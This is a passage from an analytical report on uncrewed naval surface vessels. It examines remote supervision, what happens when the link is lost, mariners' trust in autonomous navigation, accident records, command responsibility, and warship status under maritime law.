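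Losing the link altogether is more serious. Antennas fail, encryption keys expire, and an enemy can jam a receiver by transmitting noise on its frequency. Using the link can also give away the ship's position, because the ship has to transmit for its supervisor to see anything. The positions, courses and speeds of 20 nearby vessels would fit into about a kilobyte, which a ship can send in a brief burst. Live video can need 100 times as much data every second and makes the ship far easier to locate. The Navy's 2025 request for designs asked for ships that adjust their emissions automatically to suit the mission, so a supervisor may have the poorest view when an enemy is nearby.

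Even with a perfect link, a remote operator lacks the physical cues an officer has on a bridge, such as feeling the ship slow as it heads into a swell, hearing the engines and seeing how far away the horizon is. Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, argues that operators without these cues will depend more on their equipment, at the same time as automation moves them from acting to monitoring. From a review of earlier research, she identified seven factors that affect their decisions: decision support, trust, transparency, teamwork, the division of tasks, accountability and situational awareness (knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next).

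Lynch used several methods to study these factors, including interviews and a task-by-task analysis of a survey mission to predict which errors a control center's design could cause. She also studied the 2018 crash of a British Army Watchkeeper drone, WK050, in Wales. The drone touched down, but its software did not register the landing, and it began to climb for another attempt. The operators had seen it running across the grass and cut the engine, and it came down in a tree. Their decision would have made sense if the drone had still been on the ground, but it was already in the air. A supervisor who takes over a ship halfway through a turn could make the same mistake.

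Methods like Lynch's can expose a confusing display before anyone builds it, which is useful when few such control centers exist. They can't show how often operators would make the predicted errors at sea.

A supervisor also needs time to take over. He has to notice the alarm, work out where the ships are and what the software was doing, and choose a maneuver. Suppose this takes six minutes. In the earlier example, that delay, starting at 6 miles, would increase the turn needed to pass a mile apart by about half. If the alarm came only at 2 miles, the delay would use up all the time left. A vessel master has already been watching through the window and can press the button at once.

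Software that alerts the supervisor before it is clear that help is needed gives them more time to respond but interrupts them more often. The interruptions become a problem when one person supervises several ships.

### One person watching several ships

To save labor, the Navy needs each person ashore to watch more than one ship. One of the "strongly desired" features in its 2025 request for designs is a single control station that can handle several USVs at once.

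Whether one person can do this depends mostly on traffic. The table shows the chance that the supervisor is already handling at least one encounter when a new one begins, at the open-ocean and strait rates used earlier. It assumes that encounters happen at random and that each occupies him for 15 minutes.

| Ships per supervisor | Open ocean, one encounter a day each | Busy strait, ten a day each |
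|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 4 | 4% | 34% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 30 | 27% | 96% |

One person could plausibly watch ten ships in mid-ocean if the software handles most encounters properly, because the supervisor's inattention would rarely coincide with a software failure. In a strait, even four ships would often need the supervisor's attention at the same time. The figures are optimistic for ships that sail together, since they meet the same fishing fleet at once, and they leave out machinery alarms. A navy could partly solve this by assigning more supervisors to a ship as it approaches land, much as a merchant captain comes to the bridge for a difficult passage.

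### Telling the supervisor why the ship is turning

A supervisor who understood what the software was doing could take over faster, or decide sooner that he didn't need to. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) tests a program that gives him contrastive explanations of why the software chose one maneuver instead of another.

The navigation software in the experiment adds up seven penalties for each possible maneuver and picks the maneuver with the lowest total. The penalties cover collision risk, violations of the COLREGs, departures from the planned course and speed, and abrupt changes. The explanation program compares the chosen maneuver with the original route and with one alternative, such as a turn to port. It finds the penalty on which the chosen maneuver has the largest advantage over the other, and describes that advantage in a sentence with a number a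 mariner would recognize.

Suppose the software gives a turn to starboard 2 penalty points for collision risk and 3 for leaving the route, and gives carrying on 9 for risk and none for the route. It chooses the turn because the total is lower, 5 against 9. The turn's biggest advantage is in collision risk, so the supervisor would read that it gives a larger closest point of approach. He would not read about the 3 points for leaving the route, because the method leaves out any factor on which the rejected maneuver did better. He gets the strongest argument for the software's choice and none against it, which may not be what he needs to catch its mistakes.

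Four experienced mariners took part, all of whom held or had held certificates as senior deck officers. Each watched four videos of simulated encounters on a screen that showed a map, the proposed maneuver, the two other maneuvers and the explanations. They then either accepted the proposed maneuver or declined it and took control. They could pause and rewind the videos. Afterward they answered six questions on a scale from 0 to 10, covering how useful the explanations were, whether they contained enough information and how they affected the ability to react quickly.

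All four officers accepted the proposals in the two encounters that involved one other vessel, a head-on meeting and a crossing. Three declined the proposal in the third video, where two vessels approached head-on. They wanted to talk to the other ships and to choose a maneuver that broke one of the COLREGs. One officer declined the proposal in the fourth, where the ship had to give way to one vessel and stand on for another.

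The officers rated the explanations as helpful for understanding the software's reasoning and liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that they had enough information to decide, and their answers suggested that the explanations added to their workload. One said he had ignored the explanations in the first video because he could see what the ship was doing from its track. Another thought they could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues suggest displaying explanations only when the supervisor asks for them.

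The experiment had only four participants, so none of these proportions can be precise. No one watched the same videos without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations improved decisions. The officers were under no time pressure, and Jose and colleagues warn that they may have liked the display partly because it was new. The simulated boat was 8 meters long and highly maneuverable, the other vessels never changed course, and the software knew exactly where they were. At sea, false contacts have caused a good part of the trouble. An explanation based on a false contact would be wrong even though it was clear and consistent, and the supervisor would need the camera picture to detect the error.

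The result of the third video seems the most useful for navies. The officers took control because they wanted to speak to the other vessels, which the software could not do. More explanation would not have changed that. Speaking to the vessels would have required a radio and someone to use it, and a supervisor ashore could do this while the link lasted.

### When the link or the controlling ship is lost

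A remote supervisor can therefore only partly replace a navigator, and the ship still needs instructions for when it can't reach him. Stopping is the simplest option, but under the COLREGs a stopped ship with working engines still has to keep clear of others, and it would be easy to seize. Continuing the mission keeps the ship useful, and the Navy favors this in its request for designs, but the ship's last orders may be out of date. The ship could also go to an agreed meeting place or return to port. None of these is right everywhere, so a commander would have to choose one for each part of a voyage. He would also have to decide how long contact must be lost before the ship acts on it, because a ship that reacts to every brief fade of the signal would make little progress.

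Transferring control of a USV is harder when the controlling ship is lost than it was in the 2022 exercise, when the Navy moved control ashore while everyone could still communicate. If an enemy sinks the controlling destroyer, the USV stops receiving signals, just as it would if the destroyer had stopped transmitting to hide. A second ship can take over if the USV already holds its keys and an order of succession, but the more controllers the USV will accept, the more secrets it carries for a captor to find. The two ships might also give conflicting orders if the destroyer had lost only its antenna and regained contact an hour later. Designers could deal with this by making control expire unless the controlling ship renews it, so that everyone knows when a successor may take over.

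The question became more pressing in the autumn of 2026, when the Theodore Roosevelt's group sailed with a USV. Shephard Media's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* quotes Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, speaking in Venice a week before the announcement. He said uncrewed systems may have proved themselves on land in Ukraine, but "go try pulling that ..." across 5,000 nautical miles of Pacific.

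At 12 knots, 5,000 miles takes a little over 17 days. A ship that could run for only the 30 days in Congress's test could make the crossing but not the return trip. Defiant's first passage was less than a quarter of that distance, along a coast with ports and repair yards. If the link or the controlling ship is lost halfway across, the nearest port may be 2,500 miles away, or almost nine days of sailing. A ship instructed to go home would navigate unsupervised for all that time and finish in the crowded water near land, where it most needs supervision.

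## Why do ship officers distrust autonomous navigation, and does the accident record support them?

A ship that sails home for nine days without a radio link depends entirely on its software. Few commanders would send a ship that far unless they trusted the software, and surveys suggest that seafarers generally don't. The performance of such vessels can help show whether this distrust is well founded or just a habit of the trade.

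### Too much trust and too little

Trust is calibrated when a person relies on a system as much as its reliability justifies. Relying on it more is over-trust, and relying on it less is under-trust. *Increased autonomy of maritime transport*, Aalberg's presentation of his doctoral research at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), illustrates each mistake with a ship grounding.

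Aalberg's example of over-trust is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground off Nantucket in 1995. A cable to its satellite antenna had come loose, and for more than a day the autopilot followed an estimated position that drifted about 17 miles from the true one. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the grounding to the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge. For under-trust, Aalberg uses the container ship NCL Salten, which ran aground near Trondheim in May 2025. Police believe that nobody had switched on the alarm that checks whether the watch officer is alert. This example is weaker because, as Aalberg acknowledges, nobody knows why the alarm was off.

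A captain can know how reliable a system is on average and still not know when to trust it. On the 2023 Pacific voyages, the Navy judged the software's behavior inappropriate in 14 of 183 encounters. A captain who knew only that the software behaves acceptably 92% of the time could take over in every encounter, interrupting it 169 times when the Navy found nothing seriously wrong, or never take over and accept all 14 mistakes. To do better, the captain would need to know which encounters the software is likely to get wrong, such as those in heavy rain.

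### What the surveys asked

Aalberg's figures come from a 2023 survey of about 6,900 seafarers on Norwegian ships. The 2,016 bridge officers among them trusted the automation they already had, averaging 4.08 on a scale from 1 to 5 for statements such as "I can rely on the automated shipboard systems". The full group of seafarers averaged 2.19 for statements about more autonomy, such as the claim that self-driving vessels will make seafaring safer.

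These two scores come from different groups answering different questions, so the gap between them may overstate the change in attitude. An officer can rely on his autopilot and still doubt that a ship would be safer without him. Someone who thought autonomous ships were as safe as today's would also have no reason to agree that they will improve safety.

About half of the bridge officers, 1,009 captains and mates, also wrote comments. In *How Can Maritime Automation and Autonomy Be Safely Implemented?*, Aalberg and his supervisor Trond Kongsvik grouped these by topic, using a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here’s why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026) lists the 12 topics. Several concern reliability, backup systems and the ability to take manual control. Others concern emergencies, maintenance, crew numbers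 and the loss of skills. Most comments were constructive, including one that asked for long trials with people aboard. The published list doesn't show how many officers raised each concern, and those who commented may have felt more strongly than those who didn't.

A smaller survey, *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), found a milder attitude. Jirak and colleagues recruited professionals, students and alumni through the Antwerp Maritime Academy. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 finished it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch. Each participant looked at chart and AIS images from two encounters, a simple one and a crowded one with four other vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy. They wrote down what they would do, then saw the same images with advice from a "maritime assistant". The researchers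 had prepared the advice, and it was always correct.

Participants generally disagreed that the assistant was deceptive or suspicious (median 2 out of 5), but their answers to positive statements about trusting it were neutral (median 3). Trust was about the same in both encounters. It didn't differ significantly by age or experience at sea, although with so few participants the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. The survey also couldn't measure whether trust matched the assistant's reliability, because participants had no chance to notice bad advice.

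In their 2019 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Trust and Understandability in Autonomous and Unmanned Surface Vehicles*, Adesanya and Shivashankar address the military question more directly, asking whether distrust explains why the armed forces have been slow to adopt USVs. They modeled trust using factors such as robustness, regulation, risk to the force and understandability, and used S-curves, which describe how a technology spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. In their model, adoption is related to how well people understand the system, but the model doesn't measure how many naval officers distrust USVs or why. The Navy also had hardly any large USVs to adopt in 2019, which would have kept adoption low even if its officers trusted them.

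The two surveys covered mainly civilian mariners, whose answers may not apply to warships. A merchant officer may stand watch nearly alone and worry about who would evacuate the passengers, whereas a destroyer has a large bridge team and a commander who might accept losing an unmanned ship. Neither survey included questions about fighting, radio silence or controlling a USV from another vessel. Civilian opinion still matters to navies because merchant crews will meet unmanned ships at sea and merchant captains have served aboard the prototypes.

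### The officers' reasons

Many officers doubt that software can handle unusual cases. One told the Norwegian researchers that in waves of over 4 meters he didn't want to meet an autonomous ship that failed to take the "bad weather route" other ships use. Ferry captains told Aalberg that in some waters, ferries customarily wait for large cruise ships even when the COLREGs make the ferry the stand-on vessel, because a ferry can turn more easily. The cruise ship's crew expects this, so a ferry that held its course as the rules require could end up in danger.

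A programmer could add that custom after learning of it, but a naval ship's software would need to account for the customs of every coast the ship visits. The Pacific record partly supports the officers' doubts. Much of the software's trouble there came from heavy rain, rough seas and a blocked antenna, which are difficult for sensors but ordinary for a mariner. This suggests that the officers may even be overestimating the software.

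Researchers seem to raise the software's inability to explain its choices more often than officers do. None of the 12 Norwegian topics is specifically about explanations, although one asks for user-friendly systems and better training. Jirak and colleagues found that understanding an assistant isn't enough to make people trust it. Their participants generally disagreed that its output was difficult to understand, with an average rating of 1.7 out of 5, yet they remained neutral about trusting it. The explanations were simple, showing how much the rudder and speed had influenced the decision. An officer might instead want to know, for example, whether the software had noticed that a fishing boat was towing a net.

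Officers in both surveys worry that seamanship will decline. Aalberg told Norwegian SciTech News that he was surprised how many were most concerned about their own skills, and about becoming mentally lazy from just sitting there. Belgian participants thought junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic for themselves. Reliable software makes this problem worse because it leaves officers less practice. At the Pacific rate of one mishandled encounter in 13, an officer who would otherwise handle 100 encounters in a deployment would step in for about eight, and those would tend to be the hard ones.

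Remote supervisors of uncrewed ships still need seamanship, which people have so far learned by steering ships. If navies keep enough crewed ships to train these supervisors, the loss of skills is a manageable concern for now.

Autonomy may also threaten officers' sense of their profession. Respondents to Aalberg's survey took great pride in their work, averaging 4.67 out of 5 for professional commitment. After he adjusted for age, ship type, experience and other differences, each additional point of commitment was associated with a 21% lower score for trust in autonomy. But few respondents differed by a whole point, since most were near the top of the scale, and the association doesn't show that pride causes distrust.

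Aalberg's doctoral thesis, *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology* (2026), suggests that mistrust of autonomous ships may partly express an unspoken worry that seamanship will be pushed aside. The ferry crews he interviewed talked about losing the pleasure of steering by hand, and about passengers wondering what the captain was doing on the bridge. One distinguished a tool, which most of his colleagues would welcome, from a system that takes over. Fear of unemployment wasn't apparent in the interviews, though Aalberg didn't ask about job security. An officer who worries about seamanship could still be right about the radar, so his motive doesn't show whether the software is safe.

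### Trust that comes with use

The ferry crews came to trust their automated systems gradually, by using them and watching whether they did what the crews would have done themselves. Aalberg spent nine days on three Norwegian car-ferry routes and interviewed some 30 crew members. Their ferries had auto-crossing, which follows a set route and adjusts the speed, and some could also dock automatically. Auto-crossing doesn't warn of collisions or steer around other vessels, so an officer has to keep a full look-out. The crews trusted these systems highly and sometimes relied on them too much.

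Some crews used the ferry's automatic stop in a way its designers hadn't intended. As the ferry nears the dock, an alarm signals the officer to take control, as company procedure requires. If he doesn't, the system stops the ferry at a fixed point and holds it there. In fog, crews deliberately ignored the alarm and let the ferry stop, which gave them time to look around before docking. Aalberg leaves open whether this was a clever adaptation or a step toward something unsafe. The practice depended on the emergency stop, a backup that the crews had made part of their routine.

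Experience may also explain why sailors' feedback from the 2022 Rim of the Pacific exercise (RIMPAC) seems to contradict the surveys. Brian Fitzpatrick, an official in the Navy's unmanned maritime program, says in Breaking Defense's *After RIMPAC, sailor feedback shows evolving view of unmanned vessels* (2022) that sailors who worked with the four prototypes weren't worried that one would "ever run into something". They talked about payloads. They also wanted to control different types of USV from the same console. Commander Daley, whose division ran the ships, says in Defense One's *Robot Ships Debut at RIMPAC* (2022) that feedback was "very good", especially from the crewed ships.

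Both men worked for the programs they were describing, and neither cited a survey. The sailors also had good reason to be calm. Defense News reports that Sea Hunter and Seahawk each had a chase boat nearby, carrying a master and a chief engineer who could board and take control in an emergency. The sailors might have trusted the software less on a ship operating alone 2,500 miles away.

### The drone-boat accidents off California

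Two accidents in the summer of 2025 seemed to support the skeptics. In July, during a Navy test off California, a drone boat built by Saronic stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a boat built by BlackSea Technologies hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and reported it in August.

In the other accident, on June 23, a BlackSea craft suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. He was rescued and declined medical attention. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) adds that a person had sent an "inadvertent command" that started the towed boat's engine.

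An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error together caused both accidents. The failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. Two other sources said the Pentagon had since paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. The pause suggests the Pentagon had doubts about the software, but doesn't establish that L3Harris was at fault.

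These were small speedboats. The BlackSea craft is about 16 feet long and carries 1,000 pounds, whereas the Overlord ships are around 200 feet long. A small boat has less time to react because it is fast and its sensors sit close to the water. At 30 knots, it has 32 seconds to avoid a stalled boat first detected 500 meters ahead, while a large USV that detects the same boat 6 nautical miles away at 15 knots has 24 minutes. But a large USV that fails to turn would do far more damage.

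The stalled boat was stationary, so its position should have been easy to predict. If the moving boat was supposed to avoid it, the failure was basic and would worry any officer. But neither Reuters nor The Maritime Executive reports whether the moving boat's collision avoidance was on or whether a person was steering it remotely. The towing accident involved no choice of maneuver, so it isn't evidence about whether software can apply the COLREGs. It does support the concerns about reliability and about working close to these craft, such as when people board one to refuel it.

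### When full crews failed

Five years before USS Fitzgerald controlled Seahawk at RIMPAC, the destroyer was in one of the Navy's worst recent collisions, which killed seven sailors. At about 1:30 a.m. on June 17, 2017, off Japan, it was on a crossing course with the container ship ACX Crystal, which was to starboard, so Fitzgerald had to give way. According to the Navy's investigation, the officer in charge of the bridge failed to maneuver as the rules required. She didn't sound the danger signal, radio the other ship or summon the captain in time. The lookouts were watching only the port side, and the team hadn't adjusted its radars properly and wasn't using AIS.

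The NTSB's 2020 report found that the probable cause was the bridge team's failure to take early and substantial action. It also found that the bridge and the ship's combat center communicated poorly, and it criticized the Navy's oversight of scheduling, training and fatigue. Crystal's watch officer was partly to blame for noticing the destroyer late and doing too little once he was in doubt.

The second collision, near Singapore on August 21, 2017, began with a confused handover. The captain of USS John S. McCain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at once, and ordered another sailor to take over the speed. The crew accidentally moved the steering to the second sailor's console as well. The helmsman reported he had lost steering, although the ship could still be steered from the other console. When the captain ordered the ship to slow, only one of its two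 propeller shafts slowed at first, which helped swing the ship to port. It crossed in front of the tanker Alnic MC, and the collision killed ten sailors.

The Navy concluded that both collisions had been avoidable. In 2019 the NTSB blamed the McCain collision mainly on weak Navy oversight, which had left the crew with too little training and poor bridge procedures. It also found that the steering system's backup mode had let one console take control without confirmation at the other. The Navy later decided to replace the touch-screen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones.

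Fitzgerald's collision is evidence against the assumption that people aboard will handle an ordinary crossing well. With good tracks, a program that calculated the closest point of approach would have identified the danger and the duty to give way. McCain's collision is weaker evidence for either side. Exhausted or poorly trained people made mistakes, but they were using a computerized steering system whose state they had misunderstood. A remote supervisor taking over a USV could be similarly confused about who or what was in control.

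### Why the accident rates aren't comparable

The two destroyer collisions occurred in a far larger fleet. The US Navy had about 60 destroyers in 2017. If each was under way for a third of the year, together they sailed about 175,000 hours, which puts the rate at about one fatal collision per 88,000 hours. This overstates the usual rate because 2017 was an exceptionally bad year.

The large prototypes had no recorded collisions up to April 2024, but their published hours are only enough to rule out a rate above one collision every 3,333 hours. The ships could be much safer than destroyers, or they could have collisions about 26 times as often as destroyers had fatal ones in 2017. Thirty ships that each spent half the year at sea would need two years without a collision to rule out even the 2017 rate.

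| | Drone boats, 2025 | Large prototypes, to April 2024 | Destroyers, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours under way | Not published | Nearly 10,000 | Perhaps 175,000 |
| Waters | Test areas off California | Mostly open ocean | Open ocean and busy straits |
| People aboard | None reported | Usually, on the larger ships | Full crew |
| Known accidents | One collision, one support boat capsized | No collisions | Two fatal collisions |
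| Explanation of the causes | Mainly one unnamed source | Not applicable | Navy and NTSB investigations |

More hours alone wouldn't make the comparison fair. McCain was entering one of the world's busiest straits, whereas people usually steered the prototypes in and out of port. The destroyer count also includes only fatal collisions, and would be higher if it included minor ones. Publicity also distorts the comparison. The Maritime Executive points out that human-caused collisions happen regularly but that the unmanned ones have attracted extra attention.

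None of the four accidents involved navigation software on a large ship, so they give little reason either to distrust such software in general or to dismiss that distrust. The Pacific interventions are better evidence. They justify watching the software closely in rain and rough seas, but not taking over every time another ship appears on a clear day.

### Software as an adviser on crewed bridges

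In January 2022 the Navy asked companies how "bridge decision aid technologies" could make navigation safer on crewed ships and submarines. It thought installing them there might also build users' trust. Defense One's *US Navy May Put Autonomous Tech on Crewed Ships to Prevent Collisions* reports that Tom Reynolds, of the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls Industries, wanted to let autonomy "run in the background" on a crewed ship before moving to unmanned ones. Reynolds, who ran business development for a division that specializes in this technology, said it might have helped the tired or overwhelmed crews of Fitzgerald and McCain.

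The Navy does not appear to have announced such an adviser for its destroyers since then, or published results from a trial of one. The closest public step was USNS Apalachicola, the fast transport that sailed with autonomy software before delivery, but that software steered the ship instead of advising an officer who kept control.

Reynolds's claim is plausible for Fitzgerald. The software could have used Crystal's AIS signals even with a poorly adjusted radar, and kept warning the officers until they turned, though they would still have had to listen. The claim is much less convincing for McCain, where advice to turn to starboard would not have helped a helmsman who believed the rudder wasn't responding. He needed a clear indication of which console controlled the steering.

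The strongest argument for the proposal is that it would allow a fair comparison between officers and software. Suppose ten destroyers carried the software, and each spent 100 days a year at sea and had one encounter a day, the rate on the Pacific voyages. Together they would log 1,000 encounters a year, more than five times the 183 from 2023–24. The same judges could grade what the officer did and what the software recommended, without being told which was which. Their grades would provide the missing figure for how often human officers behave inappropriately.

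The comparison would be imperfect because the other ship responds to the maneuver the officer actually makes. If he turns early, nobody can observe what would have happened had he followed the software and waited. Simulation could estimate some of this, but the people running it would have to guess how the other crew would have reacted.

It is more doubtful that an adviser would produce calibrated trust. In the survey by Jirak and colleagues, participants mostly denied that the assistant had changed what they intended to do, which is unsurprising because their own decisions were generally right already. A competent officer whose adviser agrees with him day after day learns little about how it will behave when he is wrong or when its radar is full of false contacts.

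An individual officer also wouldn't see enough encounters to learn how often the software fails. An officer who stood a third of the watches on a 30-day passage would see about ten. If the software mishandled 7.7% of encounters, he would have a 45% chance of seeing no mistakes, and if it mishandled 1%, the chance would be about 90%. He could come home convinced that it never fails, much as the ferry crews came to rely on auto-crossing. A colleague who happened to see two mistakes in his first week might never trust it again.

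*Technology Trust*, a report for the Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition research program, proposes giving users a trust score, based on predicted risk, to substitute for experience they don't yet have. A score that combined the records of many ships would be a better guide to rare failures than any one officer's memory. It would need to be broken down by weather and traffic, because an average taken mostly on clear days would be little help to an officer deciding whether to take over in a rainstorm.

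## Who is responsible for the ship and its weapons when no one is aboard?

An officer deciding whether to rely on the software must also consider who will take the blame if it fails. On a crewed warship, the commanding officer does. Under US Navy Regulations, his responsibility for the ship is "absolute", and he still answers for the result of any task he delegates. The captain of USS Fitzgerald was in his cabin during the destroyer's 2017 collision, but the Navy still removed him from command.

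The Navy can hold a captain to account in two ways. His superiors can relieve him for loss of confidence without proving he did anything wrong, or a court-martial can convict him, but only if prosecutors prove he failed in a duty. The captain of USS John S. McCain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty in 2018. The Navy dropped its criminal charges against the captain of USS Fitzgerald the following year.

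Captains accept responsibility for their ships partly because they have so much control over them. A captain trains his watch officers, decides which of them he trusts with the bridge at night, writes orders on when to wake him, and can walk onto the bridge at any time. Someone in charge of an unmanned ship has much less influence over its software. He didn't train it, he can't tell from its manner that it is about to make a mistake, and a contractor may have changed it since the last voyage. Seeing a captain lose his career will also make a young officer more careful, but punishment has no such effect on software.

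### Bell's argument

Matthew Bell, an officer in the Royal Australian Navy, argues in *The Royal Navy’s future Large Uncrewed Surface Vessels and the cultural obstacles* (2026) that commanders will hold these ships back until navies settle who is responsible for them. The article was written for Navy Lookout, a website about the British fleet.

Bell credits the captain's total accountability for the caution that keeps a fleet safe. If an autonomous ship breaks a navigation rule, the fault might lie with the remote operator, the software engineer or the commander who gave the order, and naval courts are poorly equipped to try a software error. Until a navy can state "who goes to Court Martial", Bell expects senior officers to fear being the first to lose their careers over a glitch in a system they can't touch or override. He expects them to write rules so restrictive that the ship loses most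 of its value. He adds that commanders who can't understand why a USV acts as it does may use it only in low-risk roles.

The incentive is plausible, but Bell offers no survey, and no case in which a commander held a ship back for this reason, and he calls the fear only "likely". The legal obstacle also seems smaller than he suggests. US military law makes it a crime for any service member to hazard a naval vessel through negligence, whether or not he is aboard, and British service law has a similar offense. A court would try a person, and the difficulty would be proving which person was negligent.

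Clear rules about who is responsible might not, on their own, make commanders more willing to use the ship, either. If a navy announced that the commander answers for everything the software does, he would have more reason to keep the ship in port. To change his behavior, the navy would have to limit his liability, for example by promising not to blame him for a software failure if he used the ship within its approved limits.

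The size of the loss also affects how a navy judges an accident. A captain who runs a frigate aground endangers some 200 people and a very expensive ship. A navy that buys USVs because it can afford to lose them would presumably judge the grounding of one more leniently, though not a collision that killed the crew of a fishing boat.

### Supervisor, commander or certifier

A government can appoint someone to be legally responsible for the ship. In *The Warship's Remote Operator*, Cheema and Sarandinaki (2024), two US Navy lawyers writing in a personal capacity, argue that the master of a fully autonomous ship is whoever the state names, and that international law is mainly concerned with whether someone can be held responsible. After an accident, a navy would still have to decide whether that person could have prevented it.

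The remote supervisor is the obvious person to hold responsible because he is the closest equivalent of an officer on watch. If he sees an alarm in time and ignores it, he has failed in much the same way as an officer who ignores a radar contact. But he may have had no chance to act, because he was busy with another ship or because orders barred this ship from transmitting. Blaming him then would punish him for someone else's decisions.

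That person is often the officer who assigned the mission. He chooses the route, the season, how many ships each supervisor watches and when the ships must stay silent. If he knows that heavy rain interferes with a ship's sensors and still sends the ship through a crowded strait in the monsoon with nobody watching, he should answer for the result. It would be harder to blame him for a fault no one had told him about.

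A fault of that kind points to whoever certified the software. Holding the certifier responsible makes sense in one respect, because the same software runs on every ship and a single captain can neither find nor fix its errors. Navies already have people who do similar work. In testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2021), Navy officials described technical authorities who approve the standards, tools and processes for unmanned ships. In Australia the role belongs to the chief of the Royal Australian Navy (2026), who is also the Defence Seaworthiness Authority. He described his duties for the safety of ships and their people as command responsibilities, not administrative ones.

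The US Navy had no approved process for certification in 2022, according to Costello and Xu. Each significant software update would also need some new approval. A certifier who feared for his career could act like Bell's commanders by approving the ship only for calm, empty water.

Responsibility could therefore follow control, with different people answering for different failures.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
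|---|---|
| The supervisor had time to act on an alarm and didn't | The supervisor |
| The supervisor had too many ships to watch | The officer who assigned them |
| The ship sailed in conditions beyond its approved limits | The officer who assigned the mission |
| The software failed in a way that proper tests would have exposed | The certifying authority |
| The software failed in a rare way that the navy had knowingly accepted | Perhaps nobody |

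The case in the last row would occur in practice. Suppose the Navy certifies software that it expects to cause one collision every 100,000 hours, slightly below the rate of fatal destroyer collisions in 2017. Thirty ships at sea for half the year would log about 131,000 hours, so the Navy should expect more than one collision a year even if everyone did their jobs. It could investigate these collisions as air forces investigate mechanical failures, to find and correct the cause, while the government pays the damages. But a tradition of absolute responsibility does not allow for accidents that are nobody's fault, and Bell's point is strongest here.

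### Does a warship need people aboard?

Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces and bears their external marks. The ship must also be under the command of a commissioned officer and "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". The United States has not ratified the convention, but Cheema and Sarandinaki describe the definition as generally accepted customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

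On a literal reading, a ship with nobody aboard has no crew and isn't "manned". When states drafted the definition, they assumed the officer and crew would be on the ship. Some legal commentators find it hard to extend the definition to remote control and would prefer a new legal category for unmanned craft.

The other reading is based on the purpose of the definition. Its command and crew requirements go back to Hague Convention VII of 1907, which was meant to stop states from reviving privateering, the practice of licensing private ships to attack enemy trade. Cheema and Sarandinaki argue that these requirements existed to put armed ships under state control and military discipline, and that an officer can exercise that control from elsewhere. The March 2022 edition of the US Navy's legal handbook for commanders adopts this reading, stating that there is "no requirement the commanding officer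 or crew be physically on board".

The argument from purpose is persuasive when naval personnel are controlling the ship from a console. It is weaker when one officer is responsible for ten ships that are all out of contact, because it is hard to identify anyone as the crew. Its advocates here are lawyers serving in a navy that wants these ships. A foreign government that had just seized one would be free to read the article literally.

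The dispute over warship status matters less in peacetime because other government ships on noncommercial service also have sovereign immunity, which protects them from foreign courts and officials. In wartime, warship status has traditionally determined which ships may attack others, stop and search merchant vessels, or enforce a blockade.

Two other Navy lawyers, Lena Whitehead and Aaron Waldo, reject even that limit in the Lieber Institute's *Vessels of War* (2024). They argue that the definition of a warship was a convenient summary of how a state could meet its duties with the technology of the time, and never a separate legal requirement for attacking an enemy. In their example, a naval auxiliary (a military support ship that may have a civilian master) carries a missile in a container on deck. The civilians aboard only transport the missile, so the attack can be legal if lawful combatants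 elsewhere order and control the launch. On this view, a large USV could fire missiles even if it was not a warship.

Having a civilian master aboard can weaken a ship's claim to be a warship. The master on Ranger or Mariner could stop the ship with the red button, even if the remote naval officer in charge objected. Cheema and Sarandinaki warn that this could make the vessel an auxiliary and would make it harder to argue that the remote officer was fully in command. Using a naval officer as master would solve the problem.

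The Navy's new buying plans may create a similar problem for ships with nobody aboard. In their Senate testimony, Gassler and Trinque listed contractor-owned, contractor-operated ships among the options for medium USVs. Such a ship would have trouble meeting Article 29 on either reading, because it might not belong to the armed forces and its operators would not normally be under military discipline. The Navy could still use it to carry supplies.

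### Who keeps the look-out?

Warships must also follow the COLREGs. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". The look-out must be good enough for a full appraisal of the situation and of the risk of collision.

Read strictly, the look-out rule requires a person to look and listen, because sight and hearing are human senses. The drafters surely had a sailor on the ship in mind. The rules let governments exempt ships of special construction from some requirements for lights, shapes and sound signals, but not from the look-out.

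On a functional reading, Rule 5 requires the vessel to keep a look-out but doesn't specify where the look-out must be. Someone ashore who watches through cameras and listens through microphones could satisfy it. The microphones matter because a ship in fog may sound its whistle before anyone can see it. A USV without them would break the rule on either reading, however good its cameras were.

A ship that is jammed or under orders to stay silent can't send that person a continuous picture, so it complies with Rule 5 only if software can count as a look-out. That reading stretches the text further, although the rule does describe what a look-out must achieve. After a collision, a court that accepted this view could ask whether the ship detected in time what a competent sailor would have seen or heard. The prototype that lost track of a vessel because something had blocked its antenna might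 well have failed that test.

### The code for autonomous ships

The IMO's new code settles part of this question for merchant ships. IMO (2026) announced the code's adoption on May 21. It took effect on July 1 for large cargo ships that trade internationally, but governments may choose whether to apply it. According to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*, the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

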